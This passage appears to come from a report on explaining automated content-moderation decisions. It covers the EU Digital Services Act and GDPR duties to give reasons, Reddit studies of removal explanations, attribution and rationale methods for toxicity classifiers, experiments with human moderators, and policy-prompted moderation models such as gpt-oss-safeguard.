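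A Colombian case shows why a platform needs to know the cause of its software's errors. Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed every copy it found. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 percent won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, because Meta didn't trace the successful appeals to their common cause. The software matched images rather than scoring text, but a platform that overturns a toxicity detector's flags one at a time can make the same mistake.

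The board picks its cases, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store what their users post, to send a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove, hide or demote the user's post, or suspend the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The table lists what the statement must contain, according to the text published by the Council of the EU, and how much of it a toxicity score supplies.

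| Required content | Supplied by a toxicity score |
|---|---|
| What the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | A number |
| Any use of automated means to detect the post or make the decision | The fact that a detector scored it |
| The law or contractual term that the post breaches, and why it does so | Nothing |
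| How to contest the decision | Nothing |

The fourth row is the hardest to satisfy. A site that removes the father's comment can easily cite rule 3, but it must also explain why the comment breaks that rule. It can't work that out from a score of 0.87, so either someone has to read the comment or the site has to send a general sentence that would fit any removal. Article 17 leaves some room for general sentences, because a statement only has to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. But the statement must also give the user enough information to appeal effectively.

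Article 17 doesn't require the platform to disclose the score, the threshold, the name of the detector, the words that raised the score or anything about how the model works. Article 14 requires a platform's terms to describe its moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making, but only in general. The largest platforms must also explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but neither duty helps the father with his appeal.

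Article 15 requires providers to publish a report at least once a year that includes "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. It doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy or require separate figures for each group, so a low overall error rate could hide a much higher one for comments about gay people. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. This could reveal a problem like Perspective's high German scores, but not one that affects a dialect or a minority within a language.

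Under Article 20, users of online platforms can complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that the post was neither illegal nor against its terms, and it must give reasons for the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The original removal can be fully automatic, so a user who doesn't complain may never get a human judgment. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body. Its ruling doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

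Some of these duties don't apply to the sites most likely to use a ready-made detector. Articles 15 and 20 exempt small businesses, which EU rules define as having fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. One of the act's recitals also suggests that a newspaper's comment section may be a minor part of its news service, in which case the paper isn't an online platform and Article 20 doesn't apply. Article 17 has no exemption for small businesses, so a small forum must explain a removal but doesn't have to offer this kind of appeal.

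### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. In the main case about appeals, which concerns Meta, the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, RTÉ reported. If so, the father could have appealed but couldn't have told Meta that he was rejecting the claim.

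Meta avoided a fine by promising changes. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made the promises legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text box to explain their appeal and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). These changes let users tell Meta more, but they don't seem to oblige Meta to give users better reasons for its decisions. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) calls the improvements superficial and lists wrongful account suspensions among the remaining problems.

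The wording of Articles 15, 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act appears unchanged as of early December 2026. The European Commission is evaluating the act, including its rules on complaints and out-of-court disputes, and aims to finish in November 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*).

### What platforms write

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, when only the largest platforms had to report. Google Shopping submitted more than half of them, so many concerned product listings rather than speech.

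Platforms based 99.8 percent of the decisions on their own terms and only 0.2 percent on the law. The database has a compulsory field for the facts and circumstances of a decision, with room for 5,000 characters. Most platforms wrote little in it:

| Platform | Facts and circumstances |
|---|---|
| Google Shopping | One standard paragraph in 99.5% of statements |
| TikTok | One sentence in 98.5% of statements, giving the platform's own investigation as the basis |
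| Facebook and Instagram | Only two different entries, one for content and one for accounts |

In the field for content, Facebook wrote "This content was determined to violate terms of use", and in the field for the rule, it always cited section 3.2 of its terms of service. TikTok cited more specific rules, including harassment and bullying in 33 percent of its statements and hate speech in 8 percent, but in another 26 percent it cited only its Community Guidelines. A user can't base an appeal on entries like these. Kaushal and colleagues doubt that they are clear and specific enough for Article 17, but leave the legal question open.

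AliExpress, an online marketplace, gave more useful reasons, such as telling some sellers that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product. Giving useful reasons may be easier for a marketplace, since a wrong brand name is a single error that software can detect and report.

The database may make the statements seem worse than they are. A platform can give a user more information than it gives the Commission, and the Commission's template had no field for appeal information, although Article 17 requires statements to include it. The sample also dates from the database's first months.

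Other studies found different weaknesses. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared social media platforms' entries with their own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined moderation during an election. When an entry gave the type of content only as "other", the study had to search a free-text field to identify it. For researchers, the database is still a big improvement on yearly totals. For instance, it records whether each decision was fully, partly or not at all automated, and *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) used this field.

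### The right to an explanation under privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to more detail about how a decision was made. If a company makes an automated decision about someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, but it doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because most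 people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

Following the court's suggestion would mean telling the father something like "without the word 'gay', your comment would have scored 0.35". That would reveal more than the DSA requires and help him show that the detector was biased.

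But he probably has no right to it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the regulation's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Removing one comment is unlikely to qualify, and the rules also wouldn't apply if a moderator was meaningfully involved. Suspending an account that someone needs for work is more likely to qualify. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had made such a decision when it automatically reduced the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used professionally. The court ordered X to explain the logic behind the decision. In a related case, it found that X had also breached Article 17 of the DSA. Peers notes that the EU's courts haven't yet settled whether individuals can enforce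 the DSA this way.

The supplier of a score might also have duties. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a company that sells toxicity scores could be responsible when a platform relies heavily on them to ban people. No EU court seems to have decided this, and unlike a credit agency, the supplier often doesn't know whose text it is scoring.

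These rules may change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on a position on amending the regulation (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### Whether reasons change what people do

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators decide whether to explain a removal. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts. Users who got an explanation when a post was removed had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from bots were about as effective as those from human moderators, which suggests that people can learn a community's rules even from automated explanations. But moderators chose whom to write to and may have favoured people who seemed willing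 to learn, so the explanations may not have caused the whole difference.

Reasons also affect how fair a removal seems. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after they had a post removed. Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

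Newer studies use stronger methods or look at different groups of users. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) studied 85.5 million posts in two communities and found that users who had seen explanations of other people's removals went on to post more than similar users who hadn't. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment with 97,616 people in 33 Reddit communities, testing a feature that checks a draft against the moderators' rules and can tell the author about a problem before the post goes up. With the feature, more posts stayed up for at least 72 hours, and moderators had fewer reports to review. The feature resembles Coral's warning that a comment may be toxic, except that it can name the rule. Because it can also block a post, the benefit of the message alone is unclear.

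These studies mainly measure whether people follow the rules afterwards, and better compliance is a good result only if the removals were right. If the father learns to leave out the word "gay", fewer of his comments will be removed, and a study that counts removals will record an improvement. The studies therefore support giving reasons to people who broke a rule, but they provide much less evidence about whether reasons help people whom a detector flagged by mistake.

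### The case against explaining everything

The most practical objection is that explaining every decision would take too many people. Facebook accounted for nearly 1.3 million a day of the statements that Kaushal and colleagues examined. If an employee spent one minute writing each of them, Facebook would need about 2,700 people working eight-hour days for the EU alone. Platforms therefore have to automate most explanations, and software that has no information about the reason for a decision can only repeat a template.

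A platform could save effort by explaining the rules in advance and giving detailed reasons only to people who appeal. In a randomised experiment in Reddit's science community, Matias (2019) found that posting the rules at the top of a discussion raised newcomers' compliance by about eight percentage points. But people who don't know why their post was removed may not realise they have grounds to appeal, so some wrong removals would go unchallenged.

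Explaining removals can also help people evade the rules. If a site tells a harasser which word caused a removal, the harasser can respell it or use a code word. The DSA makes a limited allowance for this risk by not requiring platforms to explain the removal of spam. For abuse, the risk is lower when the reason describes the accusation ("you accused Roma people of stealing") instead of naming a slur, because the description applies to any wording of the accusation. Withholding reasons also gives less protection than it seems to, because people can learn a filter's limits by trial and error.

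A third problem is that a reason can reassure people without informing them. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a prototype app that recommended meals, giving participants either a real explanation, an empty one that only sounded like an explanation, or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The experiment had only 30 participants and didn't involve removed posts, so the result may not carry over to moderation. If it does, a platform could make removals seem fairer by giving users a reason that contains nothing they can check, and surveying users about fairness wouldn't distinguish empty reasons from real ones. A better test would be whether people whose posts were wrongly removed win more of their appeals when they get a reason.

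## Adding explanations to a classifier

A site that already has a toxicity detector can try to add explanations to its scores. Some methods list the words that raised a score, others mark the passage that people objected to, and the most detailed name the group under attack and state what the comment implies. But more detailed explanations tend to draw less on the detector itself, so a convincing one may have little to do with how the detector arrived at the score.

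### Which words raised the score

Word attribution divides a comment's score among its words. One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. With words in place of team members, a program adds them to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the score changes when each word is added. A word's contribution is the average of its changes across all the orders.

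Suppose a detector gives these invented scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.05 |
| gay | 0.45 |
| teacher | 0.03 |
| gay teacher | 0.35 |

The two words can be added in two orders. If "gay" comes first, it raises the score by 0.40, from 0.05 to 0.45. If it joins "teacher", it raises the score by 0.32, from 0.03 to 0.35. Its contribution is the average, 0.36. "Teacher" changes the score by −0.02 when it comes first and by −0.10 when it comes second, so its contribution is −0.06. The two contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores for the full phrase and the empty text.

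For a comment of n words, the contribution of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f is the detector's score for a text with only those words. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. A comment of 20 words has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the result from a sample. LIME, another popular program, hides words at random and fits a simple formula to the scores that come back.

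SHAP and LIME can work with only the detector's scores, so a customer can apply them to a closed service, though this takes many extra queries. Other methods require a copy of the model because they use the network's internal numbers. Some of these measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and others use the network's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word as it processes the text.

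In the example, attribution shows that the detector scored a harmless phrase at 0.35 mainly because of the word "gay". A platform could use this to find other comments with the same problem, much as Hartmann and colleagues used attribution to find the group names behind commercial services' false alarms. But it doesn't justify removing a comment, since no site has a rule against the word "gay". The same word might also contribute most to the score of an abusive comment such as "Gay teachers are fine, just not with the little ones". A moderator who saw "gay" highlighted in both comments couldn't tell from that which one was abusive.

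Different explanation methods can also rank the words in a post differently. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on hateful posts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The closest pair scored only about 0.45, and LIME's rankings were almost unrelated to the others or ran slightly against them, partly because LIME scores whole words while the others score fragments of words. Still, if a software update changed the explanation method, a moderator could see different words highlighted even though the detector and its scores hadn't changed.

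### Passages that people marked

In another approach, annotators mark the words that made them object to a comment. Researchers then train a model to mark the same kind of words in new comments.

The best-known collection for this is *HateXplain*, which Hartmann and colleagues also used in their audit of commercial services. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built it from 20,148 posts on Twitter and Gab, a social network with many far-right users. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and recorded which groups it targeted. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted an average of about five and a half words per post, while posts in the whole collection averaged 23 words.

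Most of the highlights mark words a moderator would notice anyway. The three most frequently highlighted words in hate speech, two of them slurs, appear in 30 percent of the hateful posts. For offensive posts, the top three appear in 47 percent. Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words on lists of hostile terms, so the collection contains much less of the subtle abuse that a moderator might need help spotting.

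Researchers from Jigsaw and several universities organised a contest in 2021 to detect the toxic passages in a post automatically. They took 10,629 toxic posts from Civil Comments and asked up to seven raters per post to highlight what made it toxic (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*). A character counted as part of a toxic passage if most raters had highlighted it. According to the contest's web page (Toxic Spans Detection, *Task description*), moderators who deal with long comments prefer such highlights to an unexplained score, but the page gives no evidence for this.

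The best of 91 teams reached an F1 of 70.8, measured on the highlighted characters. A list of words that raters had often highlighted in the training data reached 65.0, and random guessing reached 12.2. The word list did so well because most of the highlighted passages were single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot". After five more years of progress in language models, a higher score is probably possible, but even a perfect system would mostly be finding insults.

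Some posts had no marked passage, although most raters had earlier called them toxic. One was "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", where the insult is obvious. Perhaps the raters disagreed about where it began and ended, or ticked a box for posts that were toxic as a whole. A moderator who sees no marked passage therefore can't tell whether the abuse is implied, the raters disagreed or the post wasn't toxic after all. Jigsaw lists a follow-up project that also suggested more civil wording where possible. Rewording may help an author who was rude, but not one whom the detector flagged by mistake.

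Marking words fails for implicit abuse because the objectionable part isn't in any of the words. In the comment about the new Roma family and the locked shed, an annotator could mark "Roma" and "locking the shed", but both are harmless in themselves. Marking the whole comment wouldn't help either, because it would only repeat that the comment is abusive.

### Stating what a comment implies

A structured explanation gives the reason that a toxicity score leaves out. Sap and colleagues (2020) proposed a format called Social Bias Frames and used it to annotate the SBIC collection. For an abusive post, a frame names the targeted group and the implied stereotype. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells a woman to let "one of the boys" carry something because it is too heavy for her. The target is women, and the implied stereotype is that women are physically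 weak.

The table shows what each method might give a moderator for the comment about the shed. The first row uses the simple detector from the discussion of implicit abuse, which gave each word a fixed weight.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Word attribution | "Roma" raised the score most (0.9), "nice" lowered it most (−0.5) |
| Marked passage | "Roma", "locking the shed" |
| Structured reason | Target: Roma people. Implied stereotype: they steal |

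Only the last row can be compared with a rule against demeaning an ethnic group. If the author appeals, they can dispute whether the comment implies theft.

Other formats tie each part of the reason to words in the post. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) uses one that, in the comment "immigrants are parasites", tags "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The tags therefore cover the target, the abusive words and the writer's apparent intent. Earlier researchers had argued that any explanation should include intent. This format suits open abuse better than implied abuse, which may contain no phrase to tag.

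Structured reasons are hard to produce automatically. In 2024, the best published model for these tags had an F1 of only 53. The simple detector has no information about theft or sheds, so a person or another model has to supply the reason after it flags the comment.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. They usually measure plausibility by how well the words the model relied on match the words people marked. To measure faithfulness, they change the text and score it again.

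Mathew and colleagues use two such measures, which they took from an earlier benchmark called ERASER:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r),

where x is the whole comment, r is the set of marked words and f is the score for the predicted label. If the marked words really drove the score, removing them should make it fall a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should leave the score almost unchanged, so sufficiency should be low. The second name is confusing, because a low value means that the words were sufficient.

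The example here is again the father's comment that scored 0.87: "I'm gay, and I'm tired of hearing that people like me are a danger to children." The other scores below are invented.

| Marked words | Score without them | Score for them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a danger to children" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| "gay" | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Most people would find the first explanation more plausible, because the phrase is an accusation that bigots make against gay people. But the detector hardly used that phrase. The second explanation is faithful, and it shows that the detector was wrong to flag the comment. If the platform displayed only the first explanation, a moderator might uphold the removal, and the platform wouldn't discover the bias.

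Both measures have weaknesses. An explanation that marks the entire comment gets a perfect sufficiency of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness, so Mathew and colleagues limited explanations to five words per post, about as many as people had highlighted. Removing words also leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change because the text is odd. Sufficiency can be negative when the marked words score higher alone than in the full comment.

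### Training on people's reasons

A detector might rely on better evidence if it learned from people's reasons as well as their labels. Mathew and colleagues tested this by penalising a network during training when its attention weights differed from the words people had highlighted. The table shows the results for BERT and an older type of network that processes words in sequence. The explanations come from the attention weights, and "match" is an F1 score from 0 to 1 for agreement with the highlighted words.

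| Network | Accuracy | Match | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network, labels only | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Older network, labels and highlights | 62.9% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| BERT, labels only | 69.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT, labels and highlights | 69.8% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Adding people's highlights hardly changed accuracy. The older network's attention moved closer to the highlights, but BERT's moved further away and became a less faithful guide to its output. When the researchers explained the same BERT models with LIME, the highlights made the explanations more faithful, so the direction of the effect depended on the explanation method.

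The clearer benefit was less bias. BERT's subgroup AUC, averaged across ten groups using the method from Jigsaw's 2019 competition, rose from 0.76 to 0.81. BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless mentions of a group score too high, rose from 0.71 to 0.75. This makes sense if annotators highlighted the slur or threat along with the group's name, because training on those highlights would teach the network to use the rest of the sentence too.

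Work from 2026 finds similarly small gains in accuracy. For *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark hateful words in about 16,800 posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. Qureshi and colleagues used HateXplain and BullySent, a cyberbullying dataset in the mix of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. The table gives the accuracy of the same network trained without and with the marked words. For Qureshi and colleagues, it shows the best of the four methods they tried.

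| Study | Posts | Labels only | With marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues | Telugu | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| Rehman and colleagues | Hindi | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Rehman and colleagues | English | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | HateXplain | 78% | 80% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | BullySent | 84% | 86% |

The Hindi test set had about 900 posts, so a gain of half a percentage point comes to only five of them. (The HateXplain figures are higher than those for BERT above because Qureshi and colleagues merged hate speech and offensive posts into one category.)

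The gains also seem unlikely to come from better reasoning. On HateXplain, Qureshi and colleagues got 80 percent accuracy whether they trained with attention weights or with LIME. The attention model's explanations matched people's highlights fairly well, with an F1 of up to 0.60, while the LIME model's reached only 0.22. A third method gave the most faithful explanations, and its accuracy was 79 percent.

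Rehman and colleagues improved the match further by adding words that Llama 3.1, a general language model, had picked out as hateful. The combined list looks more like a person's, but the added words aren't evidence of what the classifier used. Language models also missed some of the local meaning. One Hindi post said, to people who felt offended, that dogs were allowed to bark. Three models picked out "dogs" but missed the idiom for taking offence and the word for barking, both of which the annotator had marked.

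All this training assumes that there is a correct set of words to learn. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how far annotators agreed on those words. In what appears to be the HateXplain data, only 35 percent of the words that either of two annotators marked in a post were marked by both. One post insulted supporters of immigration and Islamic culture. Two annotators called it hate speech and marked words like "islamic" and "immigration", while the third called it merely offensive and also marked "idiot". A majority vote would have dropped "idiot", the word that may explain the third annotator's label.

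Rehman and colleagues dealt with disagreement among annotators by giving them more guidance and having them mark the posts again, which raised agreement considerably. This approach suits a site with one set of rules. Muscato and colleagues instead trained models on the spread of annotators' answers, which often improved the results, though no training method was best on every measure. They also report a trade-off between comprehensiveness and sufficiency because one tends to fall when the other rises, but this is probably a misreading. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so the pattern means that explanations tended to improve or get worse on both measures together.

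### Grading a written reason

Neither measure of faithfulness covers a reason written in sentences. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose a score for those, as the average of four parts:

- Conclusion: 1 if the explanation states whether the text is hateful, otherwise 0.
- Quotation: how much the model's estimate that the text is hateful changes when a program hides the words the explanation quotes. For a verdict of harmless, it is 1 minus that change.
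- Target: 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups, otherwise 0. If the text is hateful, the explanation must also connect the group to the hate.
- Consistency: for a verdict of hateful, 1 if the quotation part is at least 0.3 and the target part is 1, otherwise 0.

Hu and Lee graded explanations by seven language models on six collections and found differences between models with similar accuracy. On HateCheck, the small models Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B classified 85 and 83 percent of the sentences correctly. But Mistral-7B scored only 0.16 for quotation, while Qwen-7B scored 0.63, so the words Mistral-7B quoted apparently had little influence on its classifications. GPT-4o had the highest overall grade on all six collections, though not always the highest accuracy.

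An explanation can get a high grade and still be wrong. Suppose a model gives the father's comment the same scores as the detector above, and explains that the comment is hateful towards gay people because of the word "gay". The explanation gets 1 for its conclusion, 0.52 for its quotation, 1 for its target and 1 for consistency, an average of 0.88. Suppose a better model correctly explains that the comment is harmless because a gay man is rejecting a prejudice against gay people. The published formula counts a verdict of harmless as consistent only if the explanation names no protected group. This explanation names gay people, so it gets 0 for consistency and can't score above 0.75. The measure works best for reasons to remove a post and poorly for reasons to leave counterspeech up.

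Three experts with moderation experience checked 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, and their judgments of quotations and targets largely agreed with the automatic ones. When a model's verdict contradicted the label in the collection, the experts sided with the model 75 percent of the time if its explanation had a grade above 0.5. If the grade was lower, they sided with the label 77 percent of the time. Hu and Lee conclude that high grades can help find mistaken labels. But the experts saw the explanations, and a well-constructed one may have persuaded them of a wrong verdict.

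### Whether explanations help moderators

Highlighting words did little to improve people's accuracy in the largest of four experiments. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 crowd workers to predict how many other people would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 54 percent of the time without help, 51 percent when the words that a model identified as toxic were highlighted, and 52 percent when they also saw the model's prediction. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had picked many comments that the model got wrong, to see whether highlights would help people notice its mistakes, and they didn't. The study was large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points, so a smaller benefit is possible.

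Explanations that add information seem to work better. Zhang and colleagues had 454 crowd workers choose an action for 30 posts, ranging from allowing the post to blocking it. One set of workers got no explanation, one got only the name of the targeted group, and two got explanations in a format based on Social Bias Frames, written either by GPT-3.5 or by the researchers. For harmless posts, the explanation gave the reason the post wasn't abusive. The table shows how often people chose the right action.

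| Explanation | Subtle abuse | Harmless but looks abusive | Easy posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by the researchers | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points on both kinds of difficult post and made no real difference on easy ones. Explanations of any kind also slowed decisions, from a median of under 11 seconds to about 15. The researchers had decided which answers were right, so their explanations were bound to fit those answers. The result is closer to an upper limit than to what a site could expect from software. GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only 60 percent of the subtly abusive posts and produced no overall gain, though newer models would do better.

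Only one of the four experiments used professional moderators, and it measured their speed. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. They saw a third of the posts without an explanation, a third with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags like those for "immigrants are parasites". The moderators took 18.1 seconds per post on average. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, which would save about 370 hours over a million posts. The text of the rule saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 80 percent of the moderators said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt and 12 percent said they had ignored it, while 60 percent said they had used the tags consistently.

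Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. The moderators were experienced and knew the rules by heart, so generic text added little, though it might help a new moderator more. With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster and three slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, which suggests that they were still getting used to the material. The tags came from human annotators, with some deliberate errors mixed in. Calabrese and colleagues avoided automatic tags because the best model made too many mistakes, so the 7.4 percent saving assumes a much better model than existed at the time.

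In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found a large gain in accuracy with automatic tags. They recruited 100 native English speakers online to judge about 63 tweets each from *Latent Hatred*. A model trained on GPT-4o's annotations tagged either the group mentioned or the intent, such as a threat or a derogatory comparison. As a check, some people got random tags.

| What people saw | Correct | Seconds per tweet |
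|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 67% | 27 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 40 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 32 |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. The 12.9 percent that the paper highlights is instead the relative difference between these people's 79 percent and a classifier's 70 percent. Naming the group barely helped, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People also rated the classifier's confidence about as highly when the number was random, so they apparently couldn't tell whether a score was meaningful.

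The gain may have come from people relying on the model's tags rather than understanding the tweets better, since a tag such as "threat" already implies that the tweet is abusive. That would still be useful when the tags are right. Unlike Snapchat's moderators, these participants became slower, perhaps because they had less experience or because the abuse in *Latent Hatred* is mostly implied.

### When a wrong explanation persuades

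An explanation can also make people accept a wrong label. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one post joked that people in Alabama marry their relatives, calling the state the place "where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who saw this explanation, 40 percent judged the post correctly, compared with 55 percent of those who saw none and 60 percent of those who saw the correct one. This result comes from a single post, but Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations also seemed to change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

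A lack of highlights can mislead people. The model that Carton and colleagues used tended to highlight nothing when it classified a comment as harmless. When people saw the highlights without the model's prediction, the share of their answers that underestimated how many others would find the comment toxic rose from 28 to 35 percent, while the share that overestimated it fell from 18 to 13 percent. They seem to have taken missing highlights as a sign that few people would object. On a site where the detector misses most implied abuse, the same assumption would lead moderators to miss it too.

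Snapchat's moderators were harder to mislead. When Calabrese and colleagues attached wrong explanations to a tenth of the posts, the moderators' accuracy on those posts didn't change significantly either. Some of the moderators had years of moderating experience, and they had to judge the post, not the explanation. Volunteers on a small forum may be easier to persuade, although none of these experiments compared them with professionals.

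## Language models that apply a written policy and state reasons

A site can replace a toxicity detector with a policy-prompted language model instead of adding explanations to the detector. The site sends the model its written policy with each comment, and the model returns a verdict that can refer to a rule, sometimes with a reason.

### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that changing the rules behind an ordinary classifier requires retraining it. A newspaper that uses a policy-prompted model can start allowing insults against politicians just by adding a sentence to its policy.

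Moderation products differ in how much they support written policies and stated reasons. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of several such systems.

| System | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 fixed categories | A flag and a score for each category |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 hazard categories | "Safe", or "unsafe" with a category code, such as S10 for hate |
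| ShieldGemma (Google) | A written policy sent with the text | The probability that the text breaks the policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Any written policy | A verdict and the reasoning that led to it |

ShieldGemma gets its probability from a question. The prompt asks whether the text breaks the policy, and the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

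score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. A moderator can read the policy the model applied, but can't tell from the score which words broke the policy or why.

Of the four, only gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning. OpenAI released it in October 2025 as two free, downloadable models and says the raw reasoning is meant for developers and safety staff, not general users. A site that wants to tell an author why it removed a comment must therefore first turn the reasoning into a suitable explanation.

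### OpenAI's results and newer releases

The table gives the main results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The first column of figures comes from an internal test with several policies at once, in which a model got credit for a text only if it judged the text correctly under every policy. The other columns give F1 scores on two public datasets.

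| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 collection | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3 percent score requires the model to judge every policy correctly, so its accuracy on each policy could be much higher. If there were five policies (OpenAI doesn't give the actual number) and a model judged each one correctly 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. The results don't establish how well the model would moderate a comment section, because ToxicChat consists of messages to a chatbot and OpenAI gives no separate classification results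 for hate speech or reclaimed slurs.

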